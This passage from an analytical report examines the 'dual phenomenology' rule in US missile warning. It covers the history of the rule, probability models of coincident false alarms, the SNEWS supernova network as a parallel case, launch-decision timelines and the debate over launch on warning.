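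This study appeared in 1975, so it may partly reflect what DSP had turned out to be good for. A NORAD plan from October 1965 gives it some support. In the plan, NORAD asked for a launch detection system by the middle of 1969. According to the summary in NORAD's history, the system would give early warning of Soviet launches, alert the sensors that tracked satellites, and make the best use of their data. The summary does not mention checking the radars, but it comes from a discussion of tracking objects in space, so NORAD may have made other arguments elsewhere.

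### When two kinds of sensor could confirm an attack

Before DSP, the Air Force already had a system that could check BMEWS before impact. In 1968 it began using 440L, a network with radio transmitters on one side of the Soviet and Chinese landmass and receivers on the other. The signals bounced between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. A missile climbing through that layer with its engines burning disturbed the signals, and the receivers picked up the disturbance five to seven minutes after launch.

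According to Wainstein and colleagues, 440L detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches (94 percent) in 1966 and 1967, and all ten tests of the orbital weapon in 1967. Unlike BMEWS, the network did not rely on echoes, so it was a step towards diversity. But both systems used radio, and a strong solar flare can disturb the ionosphere and fill a radar receiver with noise at the same time, so both might have failed together during a flare like the one in May 1967.

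Infrared satellites were less prone to this weakness. The first DSP satellite, launched on 5 November 1970, missed its intended orbit. The next one, in 1971, reached a position where it could observe Soviet and Chinese launches. In 1972 NORAD began connecting its warning systems into a single network, according to the National Security Archive. From about 1971 or 1972, therefore, the United States could confirm an ICBM attack with both infrared and radar.

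The same ability against submarine-launched missiles took longer to acquire. A chain of coastal radars was partly working from the late 1960s and fully operational in 1971, but the satellites had trouble detecting some of the missiles. Richelson describes a September 1976 letter from the head of the Aerospace Defense Command about the ability of the third and fourth DSP satellites to detect a version of the Soviet SS-N-6, the dimmest missile of its day. If the satellites could not detect a launch, the radar's report would have gone unconfirmed.

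### When the rule appeared

The earliest traceable use of the term "dual phenomenology" is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by the American senators Hart and Goldwater dated 9 October 1980. They use it for the pairing of infrared satellites with ground radars, which they call a "fundamental and critical design feature" that had existed "for many years". They say the pairing provides a cross-check on ambiguous data.

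The senators were therefore describing something already familiar in 1980. Earlier uses may well exist in congressional hearings or military regulations from the 1970s. But infrared satellites and radars cannot have been working together before 1971, so the senators' "many years" can mean nine at most, unless they were counting years of planning.

Two older NORAD statements resemble the rule but concern finding and tracking satellites. In March 1961, according to NORAD's history for the first half of that year, the command said that a single type of sensor would not be enough. In April 1966 it required sensors using different parts of the spectrum, including radar, optics and infrared. NORAD wanted different sensors because no single type could cover every orbit, and neither statement requires two of them to agree before anyone believes a report.

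The rule has no documented adoption date. The histories by Ray and by Wainstein and colleagues do not record a decision to require two kinds of sensor, and the senators give no date for one. The senators describe a design feature that provides a cross-check, which does not oblige a commander to wait for it. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction comes closer to a rule. According to the Nautilus Institute, one section sets out how the command uses dual phenomenology to determine the threat level of a possible missile launch detected from space. The practice must be older than that document, but it is unclear by how much.

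Changes in launch policy may explain the rule better than the alarms of the 1960s do. BMEWS made a rudimentary form of launch on warning possible, and satellites made it more practical in the early 1970s, according to another collection from the National Security Archive. The archive also cites Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command. In his view, the option of launching under attack became embedded in American war plans in the late 1970s and weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. If he is right, the United States came to rely more on sensors to confirm an attack before impact as it relied less on waiting for explosions. The timing is consistent with a connection, but these documents don't show that one change led to the other.

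The satellites also changed which sensor needed checking. In 1960 the worry was that a radar might be wrong and nothing else could correct it. By 1980 the first report normally came from a satellite, and radar was used to check it.

Even then, a satellite report could have consequences without radar confirmation. In April 1981 a newly launched DSP satellite twice generated false launch warnings. The Aerospace Defense Command warned in a memo, which Richelson quotes, that the later false reports "could have resulted in unacceptable posturing" of SAC's forces. The command evidently believed that bombers might be put on higher alert before radar had confirmed an attack.

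## How far a second sensor reduces false alarms

A radar can wrongly confirm a false satellite report in two ways. It can raise an unrelated false alarm at about the same time, or whatever caused the satellite's error can cause one in the radar too. Unrelated alarms seldom coincide, and it is easy to calculate how often they do. The frequency of shared errors is much harder to estimate, and even a few can outnumber the coincidences.

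### Agreement by chance

Suppose an infrared satellite raises *a* false alarms per year and a radar raises *b*. Assume for now that the sensors are independent and that each one's alarms arrive at random, at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Two alarms count as agreeing if they begin within *t* of each other.

A radar alarm can then match a satellite alarm if it begins up to *t* before it or up to *t* after it, a window of length 2*t*. In a window of that length the radar raises 2*bt* false alarms on average. The satellite opens *a* such windows a year, so the yearly rate of accidental agreement is:

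rate ≈ 2*abt*

The approximation works as long as false alarms are rare enough that few windows overlap.

In an invented example, each sensor raises ten false alarms a year and *t* is ten minutes, or about 0.000019 of a year. The rate of false agreements is then 2 × 10 × 10 × 0.000019, or about 0.0038 a year. That is about one every 260 years, compared with a false alarm about every five weeks from either sensor alone.

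The delay before a radar can detect an ICBM does not change the formula, because the window can be centred on the time when the missile should enter the radar's view. Comparing launch points and headings makes accidental agreement even rarer. If only one accidental pair in a hundred passed that test, false agreement would occur about once in 26,000 years.

Accidental agreement can be much more frequent if the false alarms do not arrive at a steady rate. Suppose each sensor still raises ten false alarms a year, but all of them fall in the same month, perhaps because of solar activity. During that month each sensor's rate is twelve times its yearly average, so accidental agreement is 144 times as frequent. Over the whole year it is twelve times as frequent, or about once in 22 years. The sensors' alarms are no longer independent, even though no single event has triggered both, because an alarm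 in one is a sign of a month when false alarms are frequent in both.

### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose that 1 percent of the satellite's ten yearly false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radar. These shared causes would produce one false agreement every ten years. That is about 26 times the accidental rate, so they would account for nearly all false agreements. To bring shared errors down to the accidental rate, engineers would have to limit them to about one in 2,600 of the satellite's false alarms.

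Better sensors may not reduce the false alarms that both sensors share. Halving each sensor's false alarm rate cuts accidental agreement to a quarter, but if the shared alarms come from a computer that handles both sensors' reports, they continue at one every ten years. A narrower time window does not remove them either, because one fault can produce both reports at the same moment. Comparing launch points and headings does not remove them if the fault is in software that generates a consistent simulated attack.

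Years without a shared false alarm are weak evidence that two sensors don't share errors. Even if shared false alarms occurred once every ten years on average, there would be a 37 percent chance of a decade without one. To show with 95 percent confidence that they occur no more than once every 260 years on average, operators would need nearly 800 years without any. The same problem arises wherever one system checks another, including AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

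### The price in missed attacks

Requiring both sensors also raises the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose the satellite detects an attack with probability 0.95 and the radar with probability 0.90. If their failures are independent, both detect it with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The chance of failing to confirm a real attack rises from 5 percent with the satellite alone to 14.5 percent when both must detect it.

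| Reports needed | False alarms a year | Probability of detecting an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 10 | 0.95 |
| Radar alone | 10 | 0.90 |
| Either sensor | About 20 | 0.995 |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 0.0038 | 0.855 |
| Both sensors, 1 percent of satellite false alarms shared | About 0.1 | 0.855 |

Requiring both sensors probably adds less risk of missing a real attack when the attack is large. If each of several hundred missiles had a 14.5 percent chance of escaping at least one of the two sensors, both sensors would still detect most of the missiles. But some failures affect the detection of every missile at once, such as when a radar is out of service or an enemy has blinded it, and the number of missiles doesn't change the risk from those failures.

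A second sensor adds information that designers can use to make both missed attacks and mistaken launches less likely. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that nobody can reduce the first risk without increasing the second, but this applies to a single sensor with an adjustable threshold. Suppose designers make both sensors more sensitive, which raises their detection probabilities to 0.98 and 0.97 but doubles their false alarms to 20 a year each. The probability that both detect an attack is then 0.95, the same as for the original satellite alone. Both would give a false alarm together by chance about once in 66 years, whereas the satellite alone gave ten false alarms a year. Shared errors would reduce this benefit.

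### From two reports to a probability

A commander who has received two reports needs to know how likely an attack is. Bayes' rule is simplest to apply using odds. The odds of an attack after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the report if there is an attack divided by the probability of getting it if there is none.

Suppose the odds of an attack at a given moment are one to a million, and each sensor reports every real attack but also gives a false report in one of every 1,000 moments without an attack. Each sensor then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so its report multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. The odds rise to one to 1,000 after the satellite's report, and to even after a report from an independent radar. Because attacks are so rare, there is still a 50% chance of a false alarm after both sensors report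 an attack.

If the radar always shares the satellite's errors, its report adds nothing and the odds stay at one to 1,000. Sharing even a small fraction of those errors makes the radar's report much weaker evidence. If 1 percent of the satellite's false reports also appear on the radar, the chance of a false radar report after a false satellite report is about 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The radar's likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 90, and the odds after both reports are about one to 11. The probability of a real attack after the same two reports is then about 8 percent, compared with 50 percent if the sensors' errors were independent.

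The rule also works when a radar reports nothing by the time it should have detected the missile. Its silence divides the odds of an attack by about ten if it detects 90 percent of real attacks, and by about 100 if it detects 99 percent. The silence is strong evidence that a satellite is wrong only if the radar rarely misses real missiles.

Leaders start from higher odds of an attack during a crisis. If an attack already seems a thousand times more likely than usual, one sensor's report brings the odds to even, and a second independent report raises them to 1,000 to 1. This reasoning is sound if the crisis really has made an attack that much more likely, but leaders who overestimate the danger will also put too much trust in every alarm that follows.

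### A coincidence system for supernovae

Astronomers use the same arithmetic in a civil warning system. The SuperNova Early Warning System (SNEWS) connects detectors of neutrinos, particles that can escape a collapsing star hours before its light appears. Antonioli, Fienberg and colleagues, in *SNEWS*, describe a network with detectors in Japan, Canada and Italy. Each detector produces false alarms from causes such as flashing light sensors and faulty electronics. Scholberg explains in an earlier paper, also titled *SNEWS*, that if a detector worked alone, somebody would have to check each alarm before telling astronomers, who could miss the first light of the explosion because of the delay. Agreement between detectors gives enough confidence to send an alert automatically.

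The organisers chose a target of one false alert a century. They allow each detector an average of one alarm a week, and count alarms within ten seconds of each other as a coincidence. For one pair of detectors, 2*abt gives an accidental coincidence about once in 580 years. Four detectors make six pairs, which shortens the interval to about 97 years, close to the target. Five detectors make ten pairs, which shortens it to about 58 years. Antonioli and colleagues so accept the weekly rate only with four or fewer detectors, or if three of them must agree.

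When any two sensors can confirm an event, adding sensors makes false confirmations more frequent. The same happens in a missile warning system that adds satellites and radars, unless it also tightens its conditions for a match.

A SNEWS alert is easier to interpret than a missile warning because scientists know roughly how often supernovae occur, while nobody has a comparable rate for nuclear attacks. Antonioli and colleagues give a typical estimate of one supernova in the galaxy every 30 years. If the detectors miss none of them, there should be about three real alerts for each false one, so an alert has about a 77 percent chance of being real.

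The formula covers only accidental coincidences, but Antonioli and colleagues also consider false alerts with a common cause. Detectors close together could share electrical noise, air pressure or ground shaking. For distant detectors they consider solar flares and earthquakes, and find neither very plausible. They take hacking more seriously. A hacker who broke into the central computer could send astronomers a false alert without touching any detector, so the network keeps the computer at a national laboratory with staff responsible for its security.

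By the standard definition, SNEWS does not have dual phenomenology, because all its detectors respond to neutrinos. Its detectors are independent because they are far apart, run by separate teams and designed differently. The Japanese detector uses ordinary water, the Canadian one mainly heavy water, and the Italian one a liquid that gives off light when a particle passes through. Each team decides for itself what counts as an alarm and does not send its detailed neutrino data to the central computer. This resembles the "independent assessment chains" that Richter and Tom include in their version of the missile rule.

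When Antonioli and colleagues wrote, the network had never recorded a coincidence, real or accidental, except in a test with deliberately high alarm rates. Such a test is a quick way to check the predicted rate of accidental coincidences. If every detector's alarm rate rises a hundredfold, accidental coincidences between two detectors become 10,000 times as frequent and should occur about once every three weeks. But a rare fault that affects several detectors could still go unnoticed.

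### Marsh's model of a double false alarm

Marsh, a lieutenant in the US Navy, used similar arithmetic to estimate how often false alarms could lead to a nuclear launch. She compared two policies. Under what she calls launch-on-warning, the President could order a launch after one kind of sensor reported an attack. Under launch-under-attack, which she describes as American policy at the time, both kinds would have to report it.

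Marsh based her rate of false alarms on threat assessment conferences, emergency calls in which senior officers join the duty crews to evaluate a serious warning. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 included six, which she treated as one a year. If a single false alarm is enough for a launch, the expected wait for an accidental war is therefore at least one year. She notes that the wait would probably be longer, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the President.

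For launch-under-attack, Marsh calculated how often two false alarms would overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which she thought crews could carry out a launch order. For ICBMs, she took this to mean the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. She seems to have assumed that each false alarm lasts a missile's whole half-hour flight, which is pessimistic. At one alarm a year, the probability that the next one arrives within 27 minutes is 27 divided by 525,600, or about 0.000051, so the expected wait is at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, which have shorter flights, she used nine minutes and got about 58,400 years. She concluded that under this policy the United States "will probably never accidentally launch a retaliatory strike".

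Some of her simplifications overstate the danger. She did not separate satellite alarms from radar alarms, so her figure includes pairs of false alarms from the same kind of sensor. If half the alarms came from each kind, 2*abt would give about 38,900 years. Other simplifications understate the danger. All six conferences took place between 1978 and 1980, and at that period's rate of two a year, her method gives only about 4,900 years.

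Marsh's assumption of independence matters far more than any of these adjustments. She also assumed that the computers were highly reliable, and she left out sabotage and human error. These choices exclude most of the ways the satellite and radar reports could be wrong at the same time.

Her evidence suggests that she should have kept them in. In all six cases, she writes, the sensor site had "absolutely no indication of a launch" on its display. If so, the false reports arose after the data had left the sensor, in communications or computers that both kinds of report might pass through. The six alarms are then weak evidence of how often sensors fail, which is what her model needed. They also suggest that the useful check was a call to the sensor site, not a report from a different kind of sensor. If one in a hundred of her yearly alarms had looked like both a satellite report and a radar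 report, the expected wait would be about 100 years instead of 19,467.

Even the number of such conferences is uncertain. Phillips lists five between January 1979 and June 1980 in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a Harvard Crimson article, but Marsh counts four for all of 1979 and 1980. One of Phillips's five began with a radar, which does not fit Marsh's statement that the sites had detected nothing.

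### Wallace, Crissey and Sennott on a crisis

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD's data but reached a far more alarming result. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack had about a 50 percent chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. The estimate applies to such a crisis, not an ordinary year, and assumes that both superpowers have adopted launch on warning. Wallace and colleagues thought both superpowers would feel forced to adopt it in a serious crisis, because missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack.

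This result is far higher than Marsh's. American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis. If a lengthy crisis lasts that long, a 50 percent chance of a trigger corresponds to a rate of about 8.4 triggers a year, more than 160,000 times Marsh's rate for a double false alarm. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about what officers would do with an unresolved report.

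Marsh describes an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey that counts every missile display conference, a lower-level call in which duty officers evaluate a possible threat. NORAD held dozens or hundreds of these a year. In the model, war follows if the officers cannot resolve the report before it is too late for the silo missiles to escape destruction.

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not theirs, shows how this produces a high risk. Suppose there are 200 ambiguous reports a year, and officers have ten minutes to resolve each one but take 3.5 minutes on average. If the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short but a few are very long, nearly 6 percent of the reports take longer than ten minutes. That is 11 or 12 a year, which gives about a 60 percent chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis.

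Marsh objected that NORAD did not regard such conferences as false alarms, and that models of this kind had hardly considered how its officers actually made decisions. She is right that most of the conferences were routine, but what they are called makes no difference if a government plans to launch whenever its officers cannot rule out an attack in time. The doubtful part of the model is its assumption that a government has such a plan. Dual phenomenology instead requires officers to confirm an attack, and a report that nobody has resolved does not count as confirmation.

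In a crisis, however, NORAD may have needed only one sensor to reach high confidence. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of the procedure. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the broader evidence about whether an adversary was preparing to attack. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of those signs and a false alarm from a single sensor the other.

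The coincidence formula shows why this is dangerous. Two false alarms rarely coincide when each lasts only minutes, but a judgement that an attack is likely can last for weeks, and any false alarm during those weeks will coincide with it. The rate of false confirmation then rises from 2*abt* to *a* + *b*. With the invented rates used earlier, that is 20 a year, or about an 80 percent chance of at least one false confirmation in 30 days, compared with about 0.03 percent for two independent sensors.

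Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs and jamming, and in a nuclear crisis would count an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. A satellite warning should normally become less believable when radar detects nothing, but under this practice a radar that was silent because of an ordinary breakdown could make the warning more believable. It is not public whether any of this remains in current procedure. If so, using two kinds of sensor gives the least protection against false alarms during a nuclear crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

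### Inputs that are not public

Too little data is available to put real numbers into these formulas. To estimate *a* and *b*, one would need the current rate at which each kind of sensor raises false alarms that survive the automatic filters. To estimate *t*, one would need to know how closely a satellite report and a radar report must agree in time. The allowed differences in launch point and heading also matter. These figures seem to be secret, as do the detection probabilities for different missiles and launch areas and the frequency of sensor outages.

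Conference counts are a poor measure of how often sensors make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues describe the public data as limited, and the American figures they give cover only 1977 to 1983. The counts also depend on when officers chose to hold a conference. Marsh attributes part of the growth in conferences in those years to more Soviet missile tests, more sensitive sensors and new criteria for calling them, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that the sensors made more mistakes.

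The human part of the calculation is even less certain. Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the probability that leaders would launch after a mistaken warning had reached the highest level. For calm periods they had only one case, the Russian alarm of 1995, and they chose a distribution with an average of one in three. For a crisis they found no applicable case, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but any single figure for the yearly risk of accidental war therefore rests largely on a guess.

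The armed forces presumably have better figures for much of this. Marsh notes that NORAD kept a permanent record of every launch it detected, and operators must know how often their sensors break down. But even a complete record may contain too few cases to measure what share of errors is common to both kinds of sensor. Engineers have to look for those errors directly, by making each shared computer or communication link fail in a test and observing what the commanders' displays show.

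## From first detection to a declared attack: procedure and cost in time

An infrared satellite can detect an ICBM about a minute after launch, but a radar cannot do so until at least nine minutes later. By the time the radar detects the missile, American crews will have stated their confidence in the warning, and the head of Strategic Command may already have recommended a nuclear response to the President.

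### The first four minutes

The satellites send their data to NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre at the same time. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, analysts then have about three minutes to work out where the launch took place, what type of booster it was and how it climbed. This covers the steps that Strategic Command's instruction calls detection and discrimination. Hayes shows that the instruction counts any missile as a threat if it could endanger North America, the sea within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) of its coast, Hawaii, allies or American forces elsewhere.

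Crews then report to the command centres, by computer link or voice, who launched what, when and where. At NORAD, a team called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the information and advises the commander.

According to Chambers and colleagues, analysts also consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is real.

Four minutes after launch, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. This deadline comes from a minute-by-minute reconstruction in Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which Wright and Fetter use for their own timeline. Blair wrote it long after leaving the Air Force, so his times are expert estimates, not an official schedule.

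Although two commands report their confidence, both are working from the same satellite data, so their agreement does not amount to a second confirmation.

Blair described an older practice in which intelligence could stand in for one of the two sensors. That practice may explain how a team could report "high" before any radar has detected a missile.

### Three levels of conference

Officers evaluate a warning in conference calls, bringing in more senior people as the warning becomes more serious. The lowest level is the missile display conference. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how it worked at the time. When sensors detected a launch, the Pentagon's command centre opened a call with the command posts of NORAD and the Strategic Air Command. NORAD's duty director contacted sensor sites around the world and told the others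 whether the launch threatened North America. Crews followed this procedure routinely for foreign launches.

If the duty officers cannot dismiss the warning, they convene a threat assessment conference, which adds senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level, the missile attack conference, adds the President. These names date from the Cold War. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction mentions a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, but it is unclear how these correspond to the older levels.

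In practice the levels are flexible. Chambers and colleagues write that any senior leader, including the President, can call a conference at any time. Many conferences never involve the President. Advisers will probably have conferred before the President joins one, and they can end the process if they decide the warning is false.

When the President does join, some advisers may be missing. Blair lists as advisers the Chairman or Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and ten others, among them the Secretaries of Defense and State, the National Security Advisor and regional commanders. They take part only if they get on the line in time, and some have failed to do so in both exercises and real events. Those who join only listen unless the President asks for their views.

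The commander of Strategic Command has a larger role, because he always briefs the President on nuclear options. Blair says the command has also become more central to assessing the attack, and that its commander might call the President's mobile phone instead of using the formal conference. According to DeGering's *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (2016), the official warning to the President and the Canadian prime minister comes from NORAD's commander. A direct call from Strategic Command's commander could reach the President before NORAD had finished comparing its sources, and the same person would then be describing the threat and recommending a response.

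### Confirmation during the briefing

The table gives Wright and Fetter's times, in minutes after launch, for an ordinary ICBM and for a weapon that flies most of the way in a low orbit.

| Event | Ordinary ICBM | Orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams state their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President joins, if confidence is medium or high | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
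| Strategic Command briefs the President and recommends a response | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| Radar detects the weapon and teams confirm the attack | 10 | 15 |
| Warheads explode | 30 | 20 |

Even for an ordinary ICBM, the President hears a recommendation before a second kind of sensor has detected anything. Radar confirmation may arrive just as the briefing ends. Wright and Fetter put this confirmation at minute 10, and Blair puts it between minutes 10 and 15.

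In Blair's sequence, the President has to choose by about minute 17 to launch the silo missiles before impact. Officers at the Pentagon then check the President's identity, write the order and send it, which takes until minute 20. Missile crews need two more minutes to authenticate the order and prepare, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The last one leaves at minute 27, when the first incoming warheads could arrive.

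A President who waits for radar therefore has seven minutes to think if confirmation comes at minute ten, but only two if it comes at minute 15. One willing to act on satellites alone could start deciding at minute ten, when the briefing ends. For an ordinary ICBM, the rule therefore delays the decision by zero to five minutes. That is a small delay in return for protection against satellite errors, though five minutes is most of the time available.

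Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, estimates that more time is available. He allows two minutes for launching ICBMs, which leaves at most 28 minutes for warning and decision. Those two minutes match only the crews' part of Blair's sequence. The President loses several more minutes while the Pentagon sends the order and the missiles leave their silos.

### Who has to obey the rule

Wright and Fetter cite no document for their statement that doctrine allows a launch on warning only after both kinds of sensor have detected the attack. It is also hard to see how doctrine could prevent a President from giving the order.

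Chambers and colleagues describe the rule as applying earlier in the process, when signals of an attack must meet the test of dual phenomenology before officers assess them as a "viable threat". This version limits what officers can report but leaves the President free to decide how to respond.

The President's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons rests on Article II of the Constitution, which makes the President commander-in-chief. Chambers and colleagues stress that this authority includes the freedom to wait or do nothing. The President can also order the first use of nuclear weapons when no sensor has reported an attack, and so can presumably order a launch when only one kind of sensor has reported one.

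The launch sequence Blair describes does not require anyone to check whether a second kind of sensor has confirmed the attack. Pentagon officers use a code to confirm that the caller is the President. The order they send contains the chosen attack option, the launch time, and codes to unlock the weapons and prove that the message is authentic. Missile crews compare these codes with their own. All of these checks test whether the order is genuine, but the President could give a genuine order in response to a false alarm.

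The rule probably restrains a President mainly through advice. If only the satellites have detected an attack, NORAD can report that it is unconfirmed, and Strategic Command can recommend waiting. This advice would matter most to a President who was unsure, and would do little to stop one determined to launch. In an earlier article, Blair warned that a President could become "hostage to the protocol" and retaliate hastily against a false alarm. An established rule gives advisers a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on anyone's nerve.

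Less drastic steps may not need confirmation. The warning system also informs decisions about "force survival", such as moving bombers off their bases, which a commander can reverse if the alarm proves false. In 1985, according to *Defensive Watch*, "no significant action" followed a satellite report until another source had verified it, except when there was "early, substantial single-source evidence". The exception, which the article does not define, is worrying because a fault that made a satellite system report hundreds of launches could look like substantial evidence from a single source, and a second sensor should catch exactly this kind of error.

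Public documents establish that American officers use two kinds of sensor to assess an attack and that only the President can order a nuclear response. They do not show whether any written guidance requires confirmation from both kinds of sensor before a launch, or whether the 1985 exception still exists.

### Theatre warning without confirmation

Theatre commanders accept more false reports in return for faster warning. Their warning system relies mainly on infrared satellites and sends reports without waiting for radar to confirm them.

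The first crew to detect a launch reports it first, on a call named the First Detect First Report conference. The crew gives the number of launches, the nearest country and, where local plans require it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center, which verifies theatre reports, hears this at the same time as the forces under threat. It then decides whether the missile is real, but troops may already have taken shelter by the time it does. The Center gives users a "worst case" picture and points out anything it knows to be false.

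The theatre and strategic systems are formally separate, but they share satellites and a main ground station. The errors listed in the instruction include putting a theatre missile in the wrong warning category. Correct classification matters, according to the instruction, because it "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". Hayes fears that a regional mistake could now spread through a centralised warning system within seconds, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s might have contained it. Dual phenomenology should provide some protection, because a false infrared report from a regional conflict would not produce a radar track heading for North America.

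### When confirmation comes late or never

An attacker can delay radar detection by flying a missile lower. Wright and Fetter calculate flight paths to Washington from Vypolzovo, the nearest Russian ICBM field, 7,500 kilometres away. On the usual path, a missile climbs to about 1,370 kilometres and takes 30 minutes. On a flatter path, known as a depressed trajectory, it reaches only 300 kilometres and takes about 21 minutes. At its peak, the missile would be above the horizon of a radar up to about 4,400 kilometres away on the usual path, but only about 2,000 kilometres away on the flatter one.

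The flatter path requires a higher speed, so the missile can carry only 80 percent of its normal payload. The warhead also heats for longer as it re-enters the atmosphere. Wright and Fetter find no public evidence that Russia or China has tested a long-range missile on such a path, and either country might hesitate to trust an untested warhead.

Submarines can shorten the flight much further. In 2005, the United States tested a Trident II submarine missile on a depressed trajectory over 2,200 kilometres, and the flight reportedly took 11 to 12 minutes. A coastal radar might detect such a missile soon after launch, so late confirmation may not be the main problem. A President who joined the conference at minute nine would have two or three minutes before impact. The first silo missile leaves about five minutes after the President decides, so even immediate confirmation would not make launch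 on warning possible. But the attacker would have to bring its submarines close to American shores, where they would be more exposed to anti-submarine forces.

Sensors may never confirm an attack by cruise missiles, which fly low under jet power and lack the long, bright boost phase of an ICBM. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast to reach their targets undetected. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues thought the United States was many years from being able to detect and track advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons. If ballistic missile sensors detect nothing, officers have good reason to doubt a ballistic missile attack but cannot rule out a cruise missile attack.

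War could also remove one kind of sensor. Chambers and colleagues think a Russian disarming strike would probably come in the middle of a war, when they expect American warning sensors to be working at reduced capacity. DeGering notes that hackers could blind NORAD or feed it false information. Strategic Command has fallbacks for some of these failures. Sensor crews can pass reports by voice if data lines or computers fail, and a contingency procedure covers the loss of both main stations that process the infrared data. These measures help reports get through, but they cannot replace a destroyed radar.

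If officers apply the rule strictly, they can't confirm an attack while the radars are out of action, so an enemy could prevent launch on warning by destroying a few fixed sites. If they relax the rule, one false satellite report could lead to a launch, during a war that has made everyone more willing to believe it. The published procedures don't specify whether officers would relax the rule.

Keeping the rule strict seems safer, because the United States would still have its submarines if it lost its silo missiles, but it could not undo a mistaken launch. However, officers would find it hard to ignore an attack on the radars, even though such an attack would not show that the missiles on a satellite operator's screen are real.

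### An orbital weapon at 120 kilometres

The rule is hardest to meet when a warhead flies most of the way in a very low orbit. Early-warning radars can detect an ordinary ICBM warhead at 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres, but Wright and Fetter estimate that they could detect one orbiting at 120 kilometres only from perhaps 1,000 kilometres away. At that range, a radar covers only a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of its usual area, so detection depends much more on whether the warhead passes near a radar. Travelling at 7.8 kilometres a second, the warhead crosses those 1,000 kilometres in just over two minutes.

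In Wright and Fetter's timeline, confirmation comes at minute 15 instead of minute 10, and impact comes at minute 20 instead of minute 30. This cuts the time between them from 20 minutes to 5. In their conclusion, they give the radar delay as about 10 minutes, but this does not fit their timeline because it would put confirmation at the moment of impact.

Crews can also tell less about this weapon's target from a radar track than they could for a coasting ICBM warhead, because an orbital weapon has to fire a rocket to come down. In the timeline, this burn lasts from minute 17 to minute 18. Both satellites and radars can detect it, but crews cannot predict the target accurately until about two minutes before impact.

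By Blair's figures, if the President gave the order as soon as radar confirmed the attack, the first silo missile would leave at minute 20, just as the warheads exploded. If the President instead acted on satellites alone at minute 10, missiles could leave from minute 15 to minute 20. Against this weapon, the United States could hardly keep both the two-sensor rule and the option of launching on warning.

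Wright and Fetter acknowledge that late radar detection would limit how early the United States could order a launch. They still think the country would have enough time to launch a response, and that an attacker could not count on preventing one. Their view is more plausible if the Pentagon can send an order faster than Blair assumed, and more plausible for submarines, which do not need to fire before impact.

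At a range of 10,000 kilometres, a missile used this way could deliver only a third to a half of its usual mass of warheads, so an attacker would need two or three times as many missiles to strike hundreds of silos. Wright and Fetter consider another possible use, a small strike on leaders and command centres. If the attacker disguised the weapon as a satellite, the warning might last only four to nine minutes from the start of the burn. In an ordinary ICBM attack, the warning teams are only just stating their confidence by minute four. Wright and Fetter recommend preparing for the loss of Washington instead, for example by moving a presidential successor to a secure site during a crisis and briefing that person on planned responses.

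### Whether to keep launch on warning

Chambers and colleagues argue for keeping the option to launch American ICBMs before an attack can destroy them. If Russia were confident of destroying the ICBMs in their silos, along with bomber and submarine bases, it might hope to leave the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. Russia cannot be confident of this if the missiles might be launched first, and that doubt helps deter an attack even if no President ever uses the option.

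They also qualify this argument. They consider such an attack the least likely reason for using nuclear weapons quickly. The pressure to launch would be high only if the strike were massive and seemed likely to succeed, and several administrations have had a policy against relying on launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues do not want to weaken the check on false alarms to gain time. Even a perfect detector would add only seconds or minutes, they argue, so the United States could prioritize preventing false alarms and should keep using several independent sources.

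In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposes removing both launch on warning and first use from the President's options. He wanted a command system that could survive an attack and order retaliation afterwards. He argued for abandoning launch on warning because no improvement in procedure could make the few minutes available long enough for a considered decision. Michael Hayden, a retired general, said in an interview quoted in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the system was "not designed to debate the decision".

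People with experience inside the system have also made this kind of criticism. The National Security Archive (2019) describes objections by Fred Iklé, a senior defence official under Reagan, and by Blair. The American silo missiles still remained on high alert after the Cold War.

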